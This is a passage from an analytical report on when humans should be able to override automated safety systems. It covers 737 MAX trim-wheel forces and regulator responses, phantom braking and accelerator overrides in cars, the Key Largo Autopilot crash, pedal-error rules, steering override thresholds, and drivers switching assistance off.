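More turns per unit make each turn easier, like a lower gear on a bicycle, but a smaller wheel gives less leverage and makes each turn harder. The new wheel would need more force only if its handle were less than two-thirds as far from the centre as the old one's. BALPA's case for the older wheel is therefore stronger on time than on force.

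The United Arab Emirates' aviation regulator, the General Civil Aviation Authority, told the FAA that Boeing had certified the wheel forces by analysis rather than flight testing, or had tested them on aircraft other than the MAX. It wanted crews to experience the heavy wheel in training, and it wanted Boeing and the FAA to share their data. The FAA had flight-tested the wheel in mid-2019, and a US pilots' group had asked for the results soon afterwards. The group had still not received them when Aviation Week reported on the comments in 2020.

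The Allied Pilots Association raised a case in which the crew could not use electric trim to reduce the load before turning the wheel by hand. If one pilot's thumb switch fails and commands nose-down trim, the other pilot's switch can stop the movement but can't reverse it. The crew would then have to correct the whole mis-trim with the wheel, which is usually defended on the grounds that pilots should need it only for small corrections, after using the thumb switches for the large ones.

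### How the FAA and EASA replied

The FAA attributed the high forces on Flight 302 to a large mis-trim combined with excessive speed, and argued that the new software would prevent a repeat. On that view, a crew facing a fault in MCAS or the related speed-trim function may not need the wheel, because the column alone is enough.

The FAA also tested whether crews could turn the wheel if they needed to. It analysed how the force needed to turn it varied with air load and mis-trim, and measured the strength of men and women chosen to represent a range of body sizes. Then it flew the aircraft at speeds up to the operating limit, with more mis-trim than any failure of the new MCAS could cause. Its pilots measured the wheel forces and judged whether they could continue to a safe landing. The FAA concluded that turning the wheel did not require exceptional strength or skill, and left the manual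 trim system unchanged.

These flight tests address the Emirati objection that the forces were based on analysis, and they checked the forces against real air loads, which the Seattle rig could not do. But the FAA gave no force figures in its published reply, so airlines and foreign regulators could not compare them with Boeing's calculations. Its reply on wheel forces also didn't address the objection to using both pilots. When someone else asked it to assess the new procedures for a pilot working alone, the FAA answered that the MAX was certified for a minimum crew of two. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether both pilots should be turning a wheel in an emergency.

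EASA reached a similar conclusion from a narrower review, which looked at how crews would use the wheel in the stabilizer runaways that Boeing had not shown to be extremely improbable. EASA found the highest forces acceptable, provided that crews had the revised procedures and training. Its pilots took part in testing every case except one, a failure in the resynchronisation of the trim system. The pandemic had limited their access to Boeing's engineering simulator, so EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests and planned to finish its own after the MAX returned to service.

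EASA's review also found a cause of runaway unrelated to MCAS. Damage to one bundle of wires could have sent a continuous command to the stabilizer motor, and Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly again. This finding supports the unions' instinct that the wheel should be usable after faults other than the one that caused the crashes.

On balance, the regulators had good grounds for accepting the wheel on the modified aircraft. They did so mainly by reducing what a pilot might have to do with it. This is often the practical choice when a hand control is too weak and there is no room for a bigger one, but it means that the wheel is adequate only within the software's limits. If Boeing later allowed an automatic function to move the stabilizer further or faster, someone would have to repeat the force tests, even if the wheel itself had not changed.

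### The 2009 easyJet check flight

Flight 302's crew still had hydraulic power to the elevator. Pilots usually reserve the term "manual reversion" for flying without hydraulic power to the main control surfaces. On a 737, the pilots then move the elevator through cables, using their own strength. Small hinged panels on the elevator's trailing edge, called balance tabs, use the airflow to help them.

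Crews occasionally check after maintenance that they can move the controls by hand. On 12 January 2009, pilots were checking an easyJet 737-700, registration G-EZJK, over eastern England as its lease was ending. When they switched off the hydraulic power to the flight controls, the nose dropped sharply. The aircraft lost about 9,000 feet before they regained control.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the problem to the balance tabs. The aircraft had needed an adjustment after an earlier check, but the pilot and the maintenance staff misunderstood each other, so the engineers moved the tabs in the wrong direction. The hydraulic units could easily overcome the error, so it had little effect while the hydraulics were on. When they were off, the tabs pushed the elevator towards a dive, and the captain could not hold the nose up by pulling.

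Certification tests could not have caught this, because the design was sound and the fault came from one adjustment to one aircraft. The pilots found it because they switched the power off in flight, and they were lucky to have enough height. A rarely used hand control can go wrong unnoticed while the powered system works, so operators need to check it again after any maintenance that could change how hard it is to move. They should test it with plenty of height or space, and agree beforehand on the force at which they will stop and restore the power.

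## Choosing which driver actions cancel automatic braking and steering

Overriding automatic braking is far easier than turning a stiff trim wheel in a 737. In most cars a firm press on the accelerator is enough, so drivers can also do it by accident. A driver may press the accelerator deliberately because the car has braked for a shadow on the road. But the driver's foot may already be on the accelerator when a real obstacle appears, or the driver may stamp on it in panic, mistaking it for the brake. The pedal sensor can produce similar signals in all three cases, and the car has to either keep braking or release the brakes.

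| What the driver is doing | What the accelerator does | What the car should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting false braking | Goes down after the braking starts | Release the brakes |
| Accelerating around a hazard they have seen | Goes down, often with steering or an indicator | Release the brakes |
| Driving along without having seen the hazard | Stays where it was | Keep braking |
| Pressing the wrong pedal | Goes down suddenly, often to the floor | Keep braking |

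The 737's column cutout had a similar ambiguity, and Boeing dealt with it by making the cutout ignore the pilot's pull while MCAS ran. Carmakers mostly give priority to the driver's pedal input instead.

### What the pedal signal can show

Under the simplest rule, the car releases the brakes when the driver presses the accelerator past a set point, such as 80% of its travel. A high set point prevents a resting foot or ordinary cruising from cancelling the braking, but a driver correcting false braking has to press further than usual before the brakes release.

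A quick press of the accelerator is a sign that the driver has made a new decision, which pedal position alone can't show. A driver who was holding the pedal at 30% before the automatic braking and is still holding it there afterwards probably hasn't reacted yet.

Many carmakers look for kickdown, which means pushing the accelerator to the floor. In many automatic cars, the driver feels a click near the end of the pedal's travel, and the gearbox changes down for full acceleration. Few people do this by accident while cruising, so it is good evidence that the driver meant to press hard, but much weaker evidence that they meant to press the accelerator rather than the brake.

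Owners' manuals describe these rules only loosely. Tesla's Model 3 manual lists sharp steering, pressing and releasing the brake pedal, and accelerating hard as actions that stop automatic emergency braking. Toyota's manuals mention pressing the accelerator strongly, and neither company's manuals give a threshold. This may not matter to an alarmed driver, who will probably keep pushing until the car responds, but an independent assessor can't tell from "hard" or "strongly" whether a resting foot would cancel the braking.

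The law gives carmakers wide discretion over which driver actions cancel automatic braking. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries use to approve automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, requires a way for the driver to interrupt both the collision warning and the braking. In its original text, this can be any "positive action" that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency, such as kickdown or operating the direction indicator. The maker gives the approval testers a list of the actions it has chosen, which they attach to their report. The text sets no minimum pedal position, speed of press or duration.

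The driver's interruption also takes precedence over the braking requirement, which applies "subject to" the clauses on interruption. A car can therefore comply if it stops braking for a pedestrian because the driver has pressed the accelerator to the floor, even if the driver meant to press the brake.

The regulation's test of awareness is reasonable, but a pedal press doesn't show whether the driver is aware, though its timing could help. When the car can predict a collision with another car early enough, it has to warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. For a pedestrian, the warning may come at the same moment as the braking. A press that began before the warning can't be a response to it, and few drivers could notice the warning, decide that it is wrong and move a foot within 0.8 seconds. So a maker could ignore a foot already on the pedal and let the driver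 cancel braking only by pressing further after the warning. Braking would then continue for a driver who hasn't seen the hazard, but not for one who responds to the warning by pressing the wrong pedal.

Under the equivalent UN rule for lorries and buses, published on EUR-Lex, drivers should also be able to override the system at any time by a conscious action, such as steering or kickdown (pressing the accelerator all the way down). Under both rules, false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off.

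### False braking in Teslas, Hondas and trucks

The case for an easy override depends on how often cars brake when nothing is in their way. One US investigation covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,900 incidents in all, after removing duplicates from a much longer list that Tesla supplied. That is about one incident for every 27 cars. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it in the lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

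Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. None of the cars stopped completely or left its lane, and NHTSA found no crashes. The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

These Teslas were braking under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, or under Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, which use the same function. NHTSA treated this braking as separate from automatic emergency braking, which comes with audible and visible collision warnings. The investigation is therefore good evidence that drivers can easily cancel moderate, unannounced braking, but weaker evidence about whether they can cancel a sudden emergency stop with an alarm sounding.

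The Honda investigations concern emergency braking, and they look worse. When NHTSA opened the main one in February 2022, it had 278 complaints about CR-V and Accord models, including six alleging a crash. By the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which examines frequency and consequences more closely, it had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Honda's own reports brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. The agency also added newer models, which raised the number of vehicles under investigation from 1.7 million to almost three million, according to The Truth About Cars' *The NHTSA is Looking Into Unintended Emergency Brake Activation*.

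About 2.4% of the Honda complaints alleged a crash, compared with none for Tesla. These percentages don't measure how often false activations end in a crash, because drivers who crash are much more likely to complain than drivers who are only frightened. NHTSA also did not confirm that false braking caused each crash. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, because harder braking leaves less time to override it.

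Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or told them the car was working normally. Both accounts could be true, because a driver can't easily tell whether a car has braked for nothing or for something the driver missed.

Engineers also have trouble separating justified activations from false ones, a problem Betschinske and Peters (2025) discuss in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. In a simulation, an engineer can run the same scene with and without automatic braking and see whether a collision follows. In recordings from real roads, the driver has usually done something as well, so the recording doesn't show what would have happened if the driver hadn't acted. A maker that counted every cancelled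 activation as false would therefore include some activations for real hazards that the driver dealt with, and perhaps some for hazards that the driver never saw.

In July 2026 Honda offered owners of 2017–19 CR-Vs and 2018–20 Accords a free software update. The first version of the dealers' bulletin, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), attributed "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to software programming issues. A week later American Honda reissued the bulletin with the same repair, but said the update enhanced the driver's experience by changing when and how hard the car slows down.

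A jury agreed with Honda that the braking system in the CR-V and Accord was not defective, ending more than eight years of litigation, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. Honda had argued that a system can be imperfect without being defective, and that its manuals explained the system's limits. The verdict doesn't bind NHTSA, whose CR-V and Accord investigation is numbered EA24002. A separate NHTSA analysis, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a summary of that case, lists 412 reports known to Honda.

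False braking may be more dangerous in a heavy truck. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, describes 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023, and it was still active when the magazine reported on it in 2026.

### How much a slow response costs

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers brake for something ahead much more often than how quickly they cancel unexpected braking, a closely related response. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), Marc Green's review of the studies of braking, put the time at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who knew what was coming, about 1.25 seconds for an ordinary but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object entering the road.

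A driver who presses the accelerator during false braking makes a similar foot movement but has a harder decision to make, because they must first check that the road is clear. With cruise control on, their foot may also be resting on the floor. One to two seconds is therefore a reasonable estimate for an attentive driver, but a slow driver could easily take longer.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 70 mph, one behind the other, and the front car brakes falsely at a steady rate *a*. Its driver cancels the braking after *t* seconds and then accelerates at a rate *b* until the car is back at 70. The driver behind does nothing. Then

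speed lost = *a* × *t*

gap closed before the driver cancels = *a* × *t*² ÷ 2

gap closed while the front car regains its speed = (speed lost)² ÷ (2 × *b*).

The table uses two braking rates, 3 m/s² and 5 m/s². At 3 m/s², a car loses about 20 mph in three seconds, which is within the range reported in the Tesla complaints. Regulation 152 requires emergency braking of at least 5 m/s². After braking, the front car accelerates at 2 m/s², which is brisk at this speed.

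| Braking rate | Driver cancels after | Speed lost | Gap closed by then | Total gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s² | 1 second | 7 mph | 5 feet | 12 feet |
| 3 m/s² | 2 seconds | 13 mph | 20 feet | 49 feet |
| 5 m/s² | 1 second | 11 mph | 8 feet | 29 feet |
| 5 m/s² | 2 seconds | 22 mph | 33 feet | 115 feet |

A car following one second behind at 70 mph is about 103 feet back, so it would hit the car ahead only in the last case. Doubling the response time quadruples the distance lost. In the 2-second emergency case, more than half of that distance is lost after the brakes have released.

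These figures assume that the brakes reach full force and release instantly, and that the following driver never reacts. The second assumption is pessimistic, since most drivers would brake within a second or two of seeing brake lights. With both drivers paying attention, moderate false braking should rarely cause a collision, which fits the Tesla record. The margin is much smaller for emergency braking with another car close behind. If pressing the accelerator didn't cancel the braking, or took another second to do so, some of those cases would become crashes.

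### The 2019 Key Largo crash

The main argument against an easy override is that a driver can trigger it without knowing. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Near Key Largo, Florida, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

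After the trial, Tesla said that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which had overridden Autopilot. Adaptive cruise control normally lets drivers press the accelerator to go faster than the set speed, to pass a lorry for example, and doesn't brake against them while they do. McGee may have wanted to go faster when he first pressed the pedal, but he can hardly have been signalling that the road ahead was clear, because he wasn't looking at it.

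It's less certain that the car would have stopped if he hadn't been pressing the accelerator. In April 2019, Autopilot could not respond to stop signs or traffic lights, a function Tesla released a year later, so the car would have had to brake for the parked Tahoe. Tesla's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. Stopping from 62 mph takes about 160 feet of hard braking. Tesla maintained that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Pressing the accelerator removed one chance of braking, but the public evidence doesn't show how likely that braking was.

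The victims' lawyers mostly argued about what Tesla had led drivers to expect. In closing, their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said that the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. He evidently didn't consider that his own foot could prevent this. Tesla's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs had blamed the car even though the driver had accepted responsibility for the crash from the first day, Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reported.

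On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million for its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby that supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation also supports Tesla, and its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing the company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

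The verdict suggests that "the driver overrode it" may not be a complete defence, at least when the driver had reason to think the car was still protecting him. It is a poor guide to whether an accelerator press should override braking, because the jury didn't decide that question. The court also gave weight to marketing. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, warns makers that they risk punitive damages if a court views their marketing as overpromising.

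A carmaker could keep this kind of override but make it harder to trigger by accident. The car could treat a long, steady press of the accelerator only as a request for more speed, and cancel emergency braking only if the driver presses further after a warning. If a camera shows that the driver is looking down, the car could sound an alarm as soon as pressing the accelerator suspends automatic braking. A dashboard message would not be enough, because a driver searching the floor for a phone won't see it.

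### Pressing the wrong pedal

Requiring a fresh, hard press doesn't help if the driver has confused the pedals. In 2015 NHTSA put the number of US crashes caused by this error at about 16,000 a year. The figure is uncertain because investigators often have to rely on the driver's account, and the driver may believe they were braking. Crash studies find the youngest and oldest drivers over-represented, and many of the crashes happen in car parks.

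In a 1989 review, *Unintended Acceleration*, the psychologist Richard Schmidt explained how drivers can keep pressing the accelerator when they mean to brake. The driver intends to brake, but their foot lands slightly off target, on the accelerator. Because they chose the right action, they have no reason to suspect their foot is on the wrong pedal. When the car surges, they press harder, as anyone would if the brakes seemed too weak.

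Six days before the Key Largo crash, an 87-year-old man drove through Tokyo's Ikebukuro district at up to about 96 km/h, killing a woman and her three-year-old daughter. He told the court that he had braked and the car had malfunctioned, but the court found that he had been pressing the accelerator.

A driver like this pushes the accelerator quickly to the floor and holds it there, so the car's software detects what appears to be a firm intention to accelerate. Regulation 152 lets manufacturers treat this as one of the actions that cancel automatic braking.

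A newer rule, UN Regulation No. 175, instead treats a hard press on the accelerator as a possible mistake. It covers acceleration control for pedal error, which limits engine or motor power when the driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle directly ahead. In the test, the car starts 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle with the accelerator fully pressed, and the system must prevent the collision or keep the impact slow. Japan will require such systems on new cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028.

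The two rules are compatible because they apply in different conditions. A driver stopped a metre from a wall has almost no good reason to use full power, so withholding it does little harm, while a driver on a motorway may have good reason to use it. But pedal errors also happen at speeds between these, such as 30 or 40 km/h in a street full of people. At those speeds, a car can satisfy Regulation 175 and still release its emergency brakes when the driver presses the accelerator by mistake.

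Regulators have begun to look at this gap. In September 2025, Germany proposed studying automatic emergency braking together with pedal-error control, according to *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), published by UNECE. It made the proposal at a working party on automated vehicles hosted by UNECE, a UN commission. France raised false braking and driver intervention at the same session. UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that the French authorities had received hundreds of reports, and that France also drew lessons from a fatal crash in Paris. The carmakers' international association answered that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress unwanted braking. It also pointed out that the car in Paris had been travelling at 140 km/h, while Regulation 152 requires automatic braking to work only up to 60 km/h.

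The carmakers' answer deals with false braking but doesn't help drivers who press the accelerator by mistake. Making the accelerator a more reliable way to cancel braking could make those drivers' crashes worse. UNECE's *AEBS* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the working party approved a proposal by Germany and Japan for a group to revise Regulation 152, so the rules on interrupting automatic braking could change.

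### When the car should release the brakes

A maker can make the choice explicit by comparing the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the braking is false, given everything the car has measured, including the press. The car should release the brakes if

*p* × harm of continuing false braking > (1 − *p*) × harm of releasing the brakes before a real obstacle.

Suppose hitting a real obstacle would be, on average, 20 times as harmful as a few more seconds of false braking. Then the car should release the brakes only if *p* is above about 95%.

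The value of *p* depends on how often the car brakes falsely. Suppose a car model brakes falsely nine times for every time it brakes for a hazard its driver has missed. Drivers press the accelerator hard in 80% of the false cases and, through error or inattention, in 10% of the real ones. Ten activations would then produce, on average, 7.2 hard presses during false braking and 0.1 during real braking. A hard press would mean a 99% chance that the braking was false, so the car should obey it.

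If a software update removes nine-tenths of the false braking and drivers behave as before, there will be nine false activations for every ten real ones. After the same press, the chance that the braking is false is then only 88%, which is below the limit, so the car should keep braking.

These numbers are invented, but the effect they illustrate is real. An override rule that suited a car with frequent false braking may be too permissive once the maker has fixed most of it. Teslas seem to have gone through a change of this size. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some of that decline may come from owners losing interest in complaining, since complaints had risen with news coverage. Still, a maker that improves its sensors should recheck which pedal presses cancel automatic braking.

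UN rules expect the driver to be able to override the system at any time with a conscious action, so a maker can choose what counts as conscious but can't refuse the driver altogether. Drivers also need to be able to predict what will trigger the override. If the same press works one day but not the next because the car has calculated a slightly different probability, a driver facing false braking may lose a second finding out. A fixed rule that drivers can learn could therefore be safer than a more sophisticated one that they can't, even if the fixed rule is right slightly less often.

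A fixed rule might better separate deliberate acceleration from pedal mistakes if it required the driver to lift off the accelerator and press it again. A driver who wants to continue can do that quickly, while one who has mistaken the pedal will, according to Schmidt, tend to keep it down. The rule would delay every driver who is right to override by perhaps half a second, and a panicking driver who pumps the pedal would still override the system. A maker would have to test the rule on ordinary drivers before trusting it.

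### Overriding the steering

Steering is easier in one respect, because a car has only one steering wheel, but designers still have to choose how hard the driver must turn it. UN Regulation No. 79 sets a maximum of 50 newtons (about 11 pounds) at the rim of the wheel for the force needed to override lane keeping, which steers the car to keep it in its lane. The force Boeing calculated for turning the trim wheel on Flight 302 was about four times as great.

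The regulation allows a steering force of up to 150 newtons in a car's ordinary test, with the power assistance working, and 300 newtons after a failure. A driver must be able to override lane keeping with 50 newtons, a third of the limit for normal steering. Most adults can apply that force with one hand, including a driver who has just grabbed the wheel to avoid a cyclist.

But 50 newtons is only an upper limit. If a maker sets its threshold very low, a driver who leans on the wheel, reaches across the car or hits a pothole may switch the assistance off by accident. The UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, addresses this more directly by requiring the maker's steering threshold to include both a force and a duration, so that a brief knock doesn't count. The rule covers systems that drive by themselves on certain roads, at up to 60 km/h in the original version, and the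 driver can always override them, according to the text on the legal database Lexploria. It also lets the system reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Regulation 152 contains no such exception for the accelerator.

How a system behaves after a driver overrides it matters as much as the force needed to override it. Before closing an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, NHTSA compared several makers' systems. It found that Autopilot resisted a driver's steering and then switched its own steering off if the driver persisted, while other makers' systems allowed the driver to steer and then resumed automatically. The agency thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from getting involved.

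If the steering assistance switches off completely after an override, the driver has to notice that it is off, and cruise control may still be running. If it resumes by itself, a driver who steered away because the system was following the wrong line may have to do it again. MCAS had a similar problem because it also came back after each correction, though a lane-keeping system that anyone can overpower with 11 pounds of force is much less dangerous. A sensible compromise is for the system to resume after a small correction and stay off after a large or repeated one, with a sound to indicate which has happened.

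### Why a robot's enabling switch works on both kinds of mistake

Industrial robots have a control that works well when a technician panics. A technician who has to work close to a moving robot, for instance to program it, holds a handset with a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the technician keeps the switch pressed to its middle position. It stops if they let go or if they clench their hand, which pushes the switch past the middle.

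Older switches had only two positions, so a frightened person who gripped harder kept the machine running. The third position stops the robot when the technician clenches, without requiring them to think. The switch also has a feature that car designers might want. When the hand relaxes from a clench, the switch passes back through the middle position without restarting the robot. The technician has to release it fully and press again to restart it.

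Pressing the robot's switch all the way stops the robot, whereas pressing a car's accelerator all the way (kickdown) is usually treated as a command to go. This difference is hard to remove because stopping is nearly always safe for a robot moving slowly beside a technician, but not always for a car. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause the crash the system was meant to prevent, and so may one that accelerates through a junction.

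An accelerator's middle position doesn't have a clear meaning either. A robot technician holds the switch halfway for only one purpose, but drivers hold the accelerator partly down for most of a journey. If a car treated a moderate press as an override and a full press as panic, it would catch more pedal errors but release the brakes for drivers like McGee.

Designers can still use the robot's arrangement where stopping is clearly safer. At walking pace with a wall or a pedestrian directly ahead, flooring the accelerator should cut the power, and the driver should have to release the pedal fully and press it again before the car moves. At motorway speed with another car close behind, a new press of the accelerator after false braking should release the brakes quickly. The maker has to choose a speed between these two at which the car switches from one rule to the other, and can't tell from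 the pedal alone whether that choice is correct.

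## Deciding whether drivers may turn assistance off in advance

Turning automatic emergency braking off before setting out removes its protection for the whole journey, or for years if the car saves the setting, whereas cancelling false braking with the accelerator removes it for only a few seconds. Turning it off in advance is also the easiest override to carry out, because the driver can do it in a parked car with the manual open.

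Deciding to turn assistance off in advance is harder than deciding to override it in the moment, because the driver has less information. A driver who presses the accelerator during false braking has usually seen that the road ahead is clear, while one using a settings menu in a parked car has only a general opinion of the system and can't know which emergencies are coming. The setting may also affect people who had no say in it, such as a partner who borrows the car or someone who buys it second-hand.

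### How many drivers turn systems off

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has twice checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for service. In 2016 Reagan and colleagues found that 93% of cars had forward collision warning on. Only 51% had lane departure warning on, which alerts a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports a second count, from August to October 2023. The table also gives the range between makers in both counts, taken from a presentation by Wakeman (2025).

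| | 2016 count | 2023 count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front crash prevention on | 93% | 93% |
| Lowest and highest maker | 87% and 98% | 86% and 100% |
| Lane departure system on | 51% | 87% |
| Lowest and highest maker | 21% and 77% | 56% and 99% |

Ford had the lowest share of vehicles with automatic braking turned on in 2023, because owners had turned the system off in 14% of F-150 pickups. In the Hyundai and Kia models that allowed it, 3% of owners had kept the collision warning but turned off the braking. Makers differed much more on lane systems. Among cars that could steer themselves back into the lane, 97% of Mazdas had the steering function on, compared with 35% of Fords. Another 42% of the Fords were set to give only a warning.

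The steady 93% for braking is weaker evidence than it looks. Cox and colleagues recorded braking settings in only 293 of their 2,384 cars, because they counted only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts. Most newer models from the six makers either have no way to turn the braking off or turn it back on at every start. The share of all new cars that begin a journey with braking on is therefore probably higher than 93%. But the count would miss drivers who turn off a resetting system on every trip, because the system comes back on at the next start.

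The lane figure comes from far more cars, but from a different mix of brands than in 2016. Mazda and Volvo, whose owners rarely turn lane systems off, made up about two-thirds of the 2023 sample, so part of the rise from 51% reflects which makers took part. Use also rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo when Cox and colleagues compared each with its own earlier figure, so part of the rise is real. Both counts covered a single metropolitan area, and owners who have their cars serviced by a dealer may differ from other owners.

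### Why drivers turn warnings off

Annoyance is one of the main reasons drivers give for turning warnings off, according to the surveys that Cox and colleagues review. Lane departure warnings annoy drivers more than collision warnings because they sound much more often in ordinary driving. Many people change lanes without signalling, and the car treats each of those changes as a drift.

Drivers seem more likely to leave a warning system on if it vibrates instead of beeping. In one large field study, drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the seat by nine to one. Lane departure warning was on twice as much in their car as in one that could only beep. In the 2016 count, vibrating systems were 16% more likely to be on. In 2023, Hyundai and Kia, which still relied mainly on beeps, had the highest share of systems turned off.

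Drivers also keep a system on when it works well. Earlier research by the same institute found that the most-used lane systems steered sooner and prevented more drifts. In a simulator study, drivers trusted early warnings more than late ones. A maker that delays a system's response to make it less intrusive could therefore make drivers less willing to keep it on.

The evidence for giving fewer warnings comes mostly from simulators and surveys. Drivers in a simulator found a lane warning more agreeable when it gave fewer false alarms. In a US survey about speed warnings, 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. Survey answers may not match what people do, though. Most drivers in that survey said they would leave an audible speed warning on, but it was on in only 14% of the equipped cars at dealerships.

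Factory settings may explain some of that gap. According to Mazda's manual, the 2017 CX-5 left the factory with its speed warning off, and only 2% of the Mazdas in the count had the sound on. A designer who sees low use should check whether drivers rejected the system or never turned it on.

### What the lost protection costs

The simplest estimate of the cost is

share of crashes no longer prevented = share of cars with the system off × crash reduction when it is on.

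Studies of automatic emergency braking with a collision warning have found that it reduces front-to-rear crashes by up to half. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, an account of a visit to the institute, gives the same 50%. But these studies generally compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, and some owners in the equipped group will have turned it off. The measured reduction therefore understates what the system does when it is on:

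reduction when on = measured reduction ÷ share of cars with it on.

The correction is small for braking, from 50% to about 54%, but matters much more for lane departure warning. In 2017 IIHS reported that the warning reduced relevant crashes by 11%, which was modest compared with earlier results, and suggested that this was partly because drivers often turned the warning off. If 51% of the cars had it on, as in the 2016 count, the reduction with it on would be about 22%.

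| System | Share off | Reduction when on | Crashes no longer prevented, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic braking, all cars counted, 2023 | 7% | 54% | 38 |
| Automatic braking, Ford F-150, 2023 | 14% | 54% | 76 |
| Lane departure warning, 2016 | 49% | 22% | 108 |
| Lane departure systems, 2023 | 13% | 22% | 29 |

The 1,000 crashes in each row would happen if no car had the system. They are front-to-rear crashes for braking and lane-departure crashes for the lane systems, so the rows don't measure the same harm. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* points out that front-to-rear crashes are much more common but many are minor, whereas a car that leaves its lane may hit oncoming traffic. The last row is rough because it uses an estimate for warnings, and most of the cars it covers can also steer.

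All four estimates assume that drivers who turn a system off would have benefited from it as much as everyone else. A driver who turns it off because its warnings keep sounding may follow too closely and need it more than most. An F-150 owner with a snowplough attached may have been getting little useful braking from it.

The total harm looks small because only 7% of drivers turn automatic braking off, but the added risk to each of them is large. If automatic braking prevents 54% of front-to-rear crashes, turning it off slightly more than doubles a driver's chance of running into the car in front.

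### The case for an off switch

NHTSA heard most of the arguments for an off switch while writing Standard 127, which will require automatic emergency braking on new US cars and light trucks. Carmakers and equipment suppliers described situations in which the braking could be useless or dangerous. Hard automatic braking may cause a car to jackknife if it is towing a trailer without brakes. A snowplough can obstruct the sensors. Commenters also mentioned off-road driving, tyre chains, race tracks and car washes. Hyundai's US technical centre argued that a manual switch would cover situations nobody had thought of yet.

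In its final rule of May 2024, NHTSA accepted several of these situations as reasons to turn automatic braking off, but refused to allow a general-purpose switch. It expects the car to detect a trailer or plough, turn off automatic braking and keep a warning light on while the braking is off. One maker had already built vehicles that detect a plough blade and restore the braking once the owner removes it. Where detection works, it is better than a switch because the driver can't forget to turn the braking back on. Car washes may need no exception, since the standard requires automatic braking only above 10 km/h and a car on a conveyor moves more slowly than that.

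A faulty sensor is harder to deal with. The standard requires the car to check itself continuously for malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and to alert the driver. But a car that brakes for shadows may not detect a fault. Without an off switch, the driver can cancel each false activation with the accelerator but can't prevent the next one.

NHTSA holds that makers should solve false braking by engineering. That is the right remedy, but owners may wait a long time for it. Honda owners, for example, waited for a software update for more than four years after the agency's main investigation began. The standard also does not guarantee that new cars will be free of the problem, because it requires tests for false braking in only a few specified situations, such as driving over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks.

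Some makers also argued that drivers would resent a system they couldn't turn off. The US car dealers' association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their automatic braking. NHTSA called the concern theoretical, because cars had offered these systems for years. But many of those cars had an off switch, which weakens NHTSA's reply.

Denying drivers a switch for automatic braking can also lead them to use one that turns off more than the braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade group, warned that some drivers would turn off electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, to disable the braking as well. NHTSA answered that each maker decides whether one control affects both. Pilots of the 737 MAX faced a similar choice, because the cutout switches that stopped the automatic trim also disabled the electric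 trim switches on their control wheels.

### Four ways to arrange the switch

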